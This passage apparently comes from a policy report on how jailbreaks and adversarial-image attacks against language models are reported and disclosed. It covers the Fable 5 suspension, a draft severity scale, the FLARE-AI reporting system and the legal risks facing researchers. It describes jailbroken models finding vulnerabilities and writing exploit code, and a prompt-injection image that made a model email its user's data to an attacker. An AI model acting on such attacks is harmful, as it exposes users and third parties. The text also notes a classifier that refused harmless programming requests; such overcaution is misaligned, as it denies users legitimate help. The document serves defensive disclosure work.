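Google does not think a disclosure programme is the right way to handle jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it argues that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and prefers to collect reports through its products. Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from Google's policies, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

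Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They may be right about text, but Google's argument is stronger for adversarial images. An attacker can compute a new image when one is blocked, and the best protection so far comes from retraining the image encoder, which takes much longer than adding a filter.

When repairs are slow, a company has reason not to pay for every new example, but it should still reply to the researchers who report them. A company planning years of work on robustness needs to know which attacks succeed on its current models, and acknowledging a report takes little effort. Prompt injection also harms someone other than the attacker, so the argument that an attack affects only the user's own session doesn't apply to it.

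### One researcher's attempt to report a jailbreak

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes an attempt to report a text jailbreak to three companies. Rivasseau emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, got no meaningful answer and found no other way to report jailbreaks. Rivasseau then wrote to Anthropic researchers whose addresses appeared on their papers, and one replied and promised to pass the details on.

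OpenAI answered within days of receiving a report through its general content-report form, asked for more information and forwarded the findings to the responsible teams. Google received two reports through Gemini's feedback tool and didn't reply. This is one person's experience, but it complicates the table above. OpenAI's public form worked without a secrecy agreement, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that researchers outside the bounties have no safe way to report is somewhat too strong. Both they and Rivasseau were disappointed by Google's feedback tool.

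Rivasseau couldn't tell whether the reports had led to any changes. By 5 June the Gemini model was giving less detailed harmful answers. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which didn't let users switch off its step-by-step reasoning, a restriction Rivasseau had recommended. Rivasseau would "like to believe" that the report played a part. Under the CVE system, a finder could normally check a public entry to see whether a report had led to a change.

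### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Three days after that release, Fable 5 went offline worldwide because of a dispute over a jailbreak. Anthropic had launched it alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which was available only to selected organisations, for defending computer systems. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

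On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. Their prompts got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many of the weaker models it tested could identify the same vulnerabilities. All of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

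Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Nobody could have recalled an open model in this way.

This is almost entirely Anthropic's account, and Anthropic had good reason to present the jailbreak as minor. In its 12 June statement, it mentioned only a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities. The code demonstrating an exploit appeared in its 30 June account. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't compare the two positions. It also says government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards considered both extremely strong.

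In a second dispute that month, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. There was no agreed definition of a jailbreak that either side could appeal to.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, on which it had been working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

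- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level. The grader may raise this level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and records level 0.

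Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored highly. The same result today would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Amazon jailbreak would also score at or near zero. The scale is reasonable, but Anthropic drafted it just after a dispute in which a low score would have supported the company's position. This makes outside grading more important. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to help develop it and extend it to other dangers.

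Anthropic designed the scale for text prompts and cyberattacks. The table shows how well each axis would suit the two kinds of adversarial image that do the most harm.

| Axis | Jailbreak image | Prompt-injection image |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Suits it well; the score depends on what the model knows | Suits it badly; the attacker gains a victim's data, not expertise |
| Breadth | Suits it, if graders also count the models it works on | Suits it, if graders count the requests and screens it works on |
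| Ease of weaponisation | Suits it; a finished image takes almost no skill to use | Suits it, if graders count the work of getting the image to the victim's assistant |
| Discoverability | Suits it | Suits it |

Capability gain would be the most troublesome criterion on a severity scale. Bailey and colleagues made an image that caused a model to email its user's input to an attacker. The image gave the attacker no new hacking knowledge, so a strict grader would score its capability gain as zero, stop there, and file a method of stealing private messages as "informational". A scale for prompt injection would have to start with the harm to the victim instead.

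The breadth axis needs a smaller change. An image that unlocks many kinds of request could score highly on Anthropic's axis even if it fails on nearly every other model, as the images by Schaeffer and colleagues did.

Discoverability and ease of weaponisation also depend on what the finder does. Anthropic gives a technique the lowest discoverability score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the highest once it is public. Publishing an attack therefore makes it more severe by this measure, and including finished images also raises its score for ease of weaponisation. For an open model, the lack of a fix that reaches every copy would be another reason to raise the severity level. The scale doesn't count what defenders learn from publication, so it can inform a decision about release but can't settle it.

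### FLARE-AI

A severity score is useful only if the report reaches the right people. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed to know this to set priorities.

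Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or the product through which the reporter had used it. The product matters because it can affect whether an attack works. With the same Claude model, the success of Ghostcommit, the image attack on coding assistants, depended on the coding tool.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. People who file reports wanted a short form, but people who receive them wanted detail. The resulting system, FLARE-AI, has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and hides questions that don't apply.

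Suppose a researcher has an adversarial image that makes an open model leak its users' data. The FLARE-AI form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Here only the second answer is yes. (A yes to the third question would end the submission and direct the reporter to the proper authorities, since possessing such material can be a crime.) The researcher then names the model and describes the attack. FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients: the model's developer, coordinators and incident databases. The researcher can download the file and send it personally, or choose recipients and let FLARE-AI send it.

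Some incident databases publish the reports they accept, so a researcher reporting an unfixed attack should remove those databases from the list of suggested recipients until the embargo ends. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports in one place could attract attackers, and they designed FLARE-AI not to store reports centrally.

A report sent to CERT/CC enters VINCE, its platform for coordinating disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review the report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number and a public notice. AI flaws mostly lack a coordinator and a public record, which this process would provide.

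FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened to the public on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a report file and a list of suggested recipients. Longpre and colleagues had tested prototypes with security researchers but had not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

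It also doesn't reach the companies that have built products on an open model. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through retrained models.

### The proposals behind it

FLARE-AI grew out of a proposal that 34 researchers made in March 2025. According to Longpre and Appel's summary in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the researchers asked for a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith researchers, rewards for finding safety flaws as well as security flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would pass each report to everyone affected, from training-data suppliers to app developers, and set the length of the embargo. FLARE-AI supplies the form and the routing, and CERT/CC could do part of the centre's work.

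An earlier proposal, the Coordinated Flaw Disclosure of Cattell and colleagues, addressed what counts as a flaw. Each developer would publish an extended model card stating what its system is for and which weaknesses it doesn't intend to fix. Any behaviour outside those limits would count as a flaw. If the developer rejected a report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at confidential evidence from both sides.

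Cattell and colleagues apply this to adversarial images. A developer might state that its image model is known to be vulnerable and unsuitable for sensitive uses, in which case another adversarial image would not be a reportable flaw. But if the developer put a diffusion model in front of a classifier and claimed that this stopped adversarial examples, an image that got through would count as a flaw. The rule would suit the history of failed defences, because anyone who claimed robustness would have to accept evidence against the claim. But a developer could avoid nearly all reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues would limit this by bringing common uses into scope even if the developer hadn't planned for them.

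A company that receives a properly formatted report can still ignore it or call it harmless, and neither the FLARE-AI form nor the routing gives the finder a right to appeal.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law in the United States

Researchers who report a flaw admit that they looked for it, which may be legally risky. The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the second prohibition covers entering files or areas that are closed to a user, but not using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who studies a model's harmful answers rather than its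 security.

The risk depends heavily on where the test takes place. A researcher who attacks a downloaded model on a private machine doesn't access anyone else's computer. Testing a hosted product through an ordinary account may break the company's terms of use, and the most likely penalty is losing the account. The Federation of American Scientists points out that researchers need an account to study most generative AI services. Planting a working prompt-injection image on a public web page is much more dangerous, legally and otherwise, because other people's AI assistants may load it and act on it.

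Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The government reviews exceptions every three years, and one covers good-faith security research. In October 2024 it declined to add an exception for research into bias and other failings of generative AI. The Copyright Office reasoned that the obstacles researchers had described came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms. A researcher who treats a jailbreak image as a security problem may therefore have stronger legal protection than one who uses the same image to study harmful or biased answers.

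### Safe-harbour promises

Companies can reduce these risks by promising not to sue or ban good-faith researchers. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and in 18 per cent of the others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* objected in 2024 that existing promises protected security research but not safety research. It also noted that Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers could not know in advance whether they would be protected.

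Longpre and Appel propose a firmer rule, under which a company would agree not to take legal action against a researcher unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its published testing rules. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for many companies, introduced a standard safe harbor promise for AI research. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* describes it as a companion to HackerOne's 2022 promise for ordinary software. The new promise should spare researchers from having to interpret each company's own wording, but it binds only the organisations that adopt it.

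CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI, for example, selects members of its testing network by application and commissions their work. In August 2026 it was still unclear whether safe-harbour promises covered jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned that month that they may not, because companies so often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer these promises. A company's promise also does not bind prosecutors or other companies, which matters when a researcher tests one image on several firms' models.

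### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to resist outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, the protection must cover "adversarial examples", which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. Under the Act as passed, most duties for high-risk systems start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

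Article 15 doesn't set a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. A company could try to satisfy it with an image filter that stops only attackers who haven't planned for the filter, unless the assessor requires testing with an adaptive attack.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Their developers have had to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. The Act doesn't specify how much of the testing must involve images.

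Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which Longpre and colleagues cite as an example of mandatory incident reporting, requires providers of high-risk systems to notify the authorities of serious incidents. It covers harm that has already happened, so it wouldn't apply to an adversarial image that has worked only in a laboratory. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for European regulators.

The EU AI Act doesn't require independent researchers to report what they find, and it doesn't give them legal immunity for their research. Most small open models fall outside its systemic-risk rules, and a model by itself is not a high-risk system. A company that builds a model into a high-risk product must protect that product from adversarial images, but the Act doesn't require a researcher who finds such an image to tell the company.
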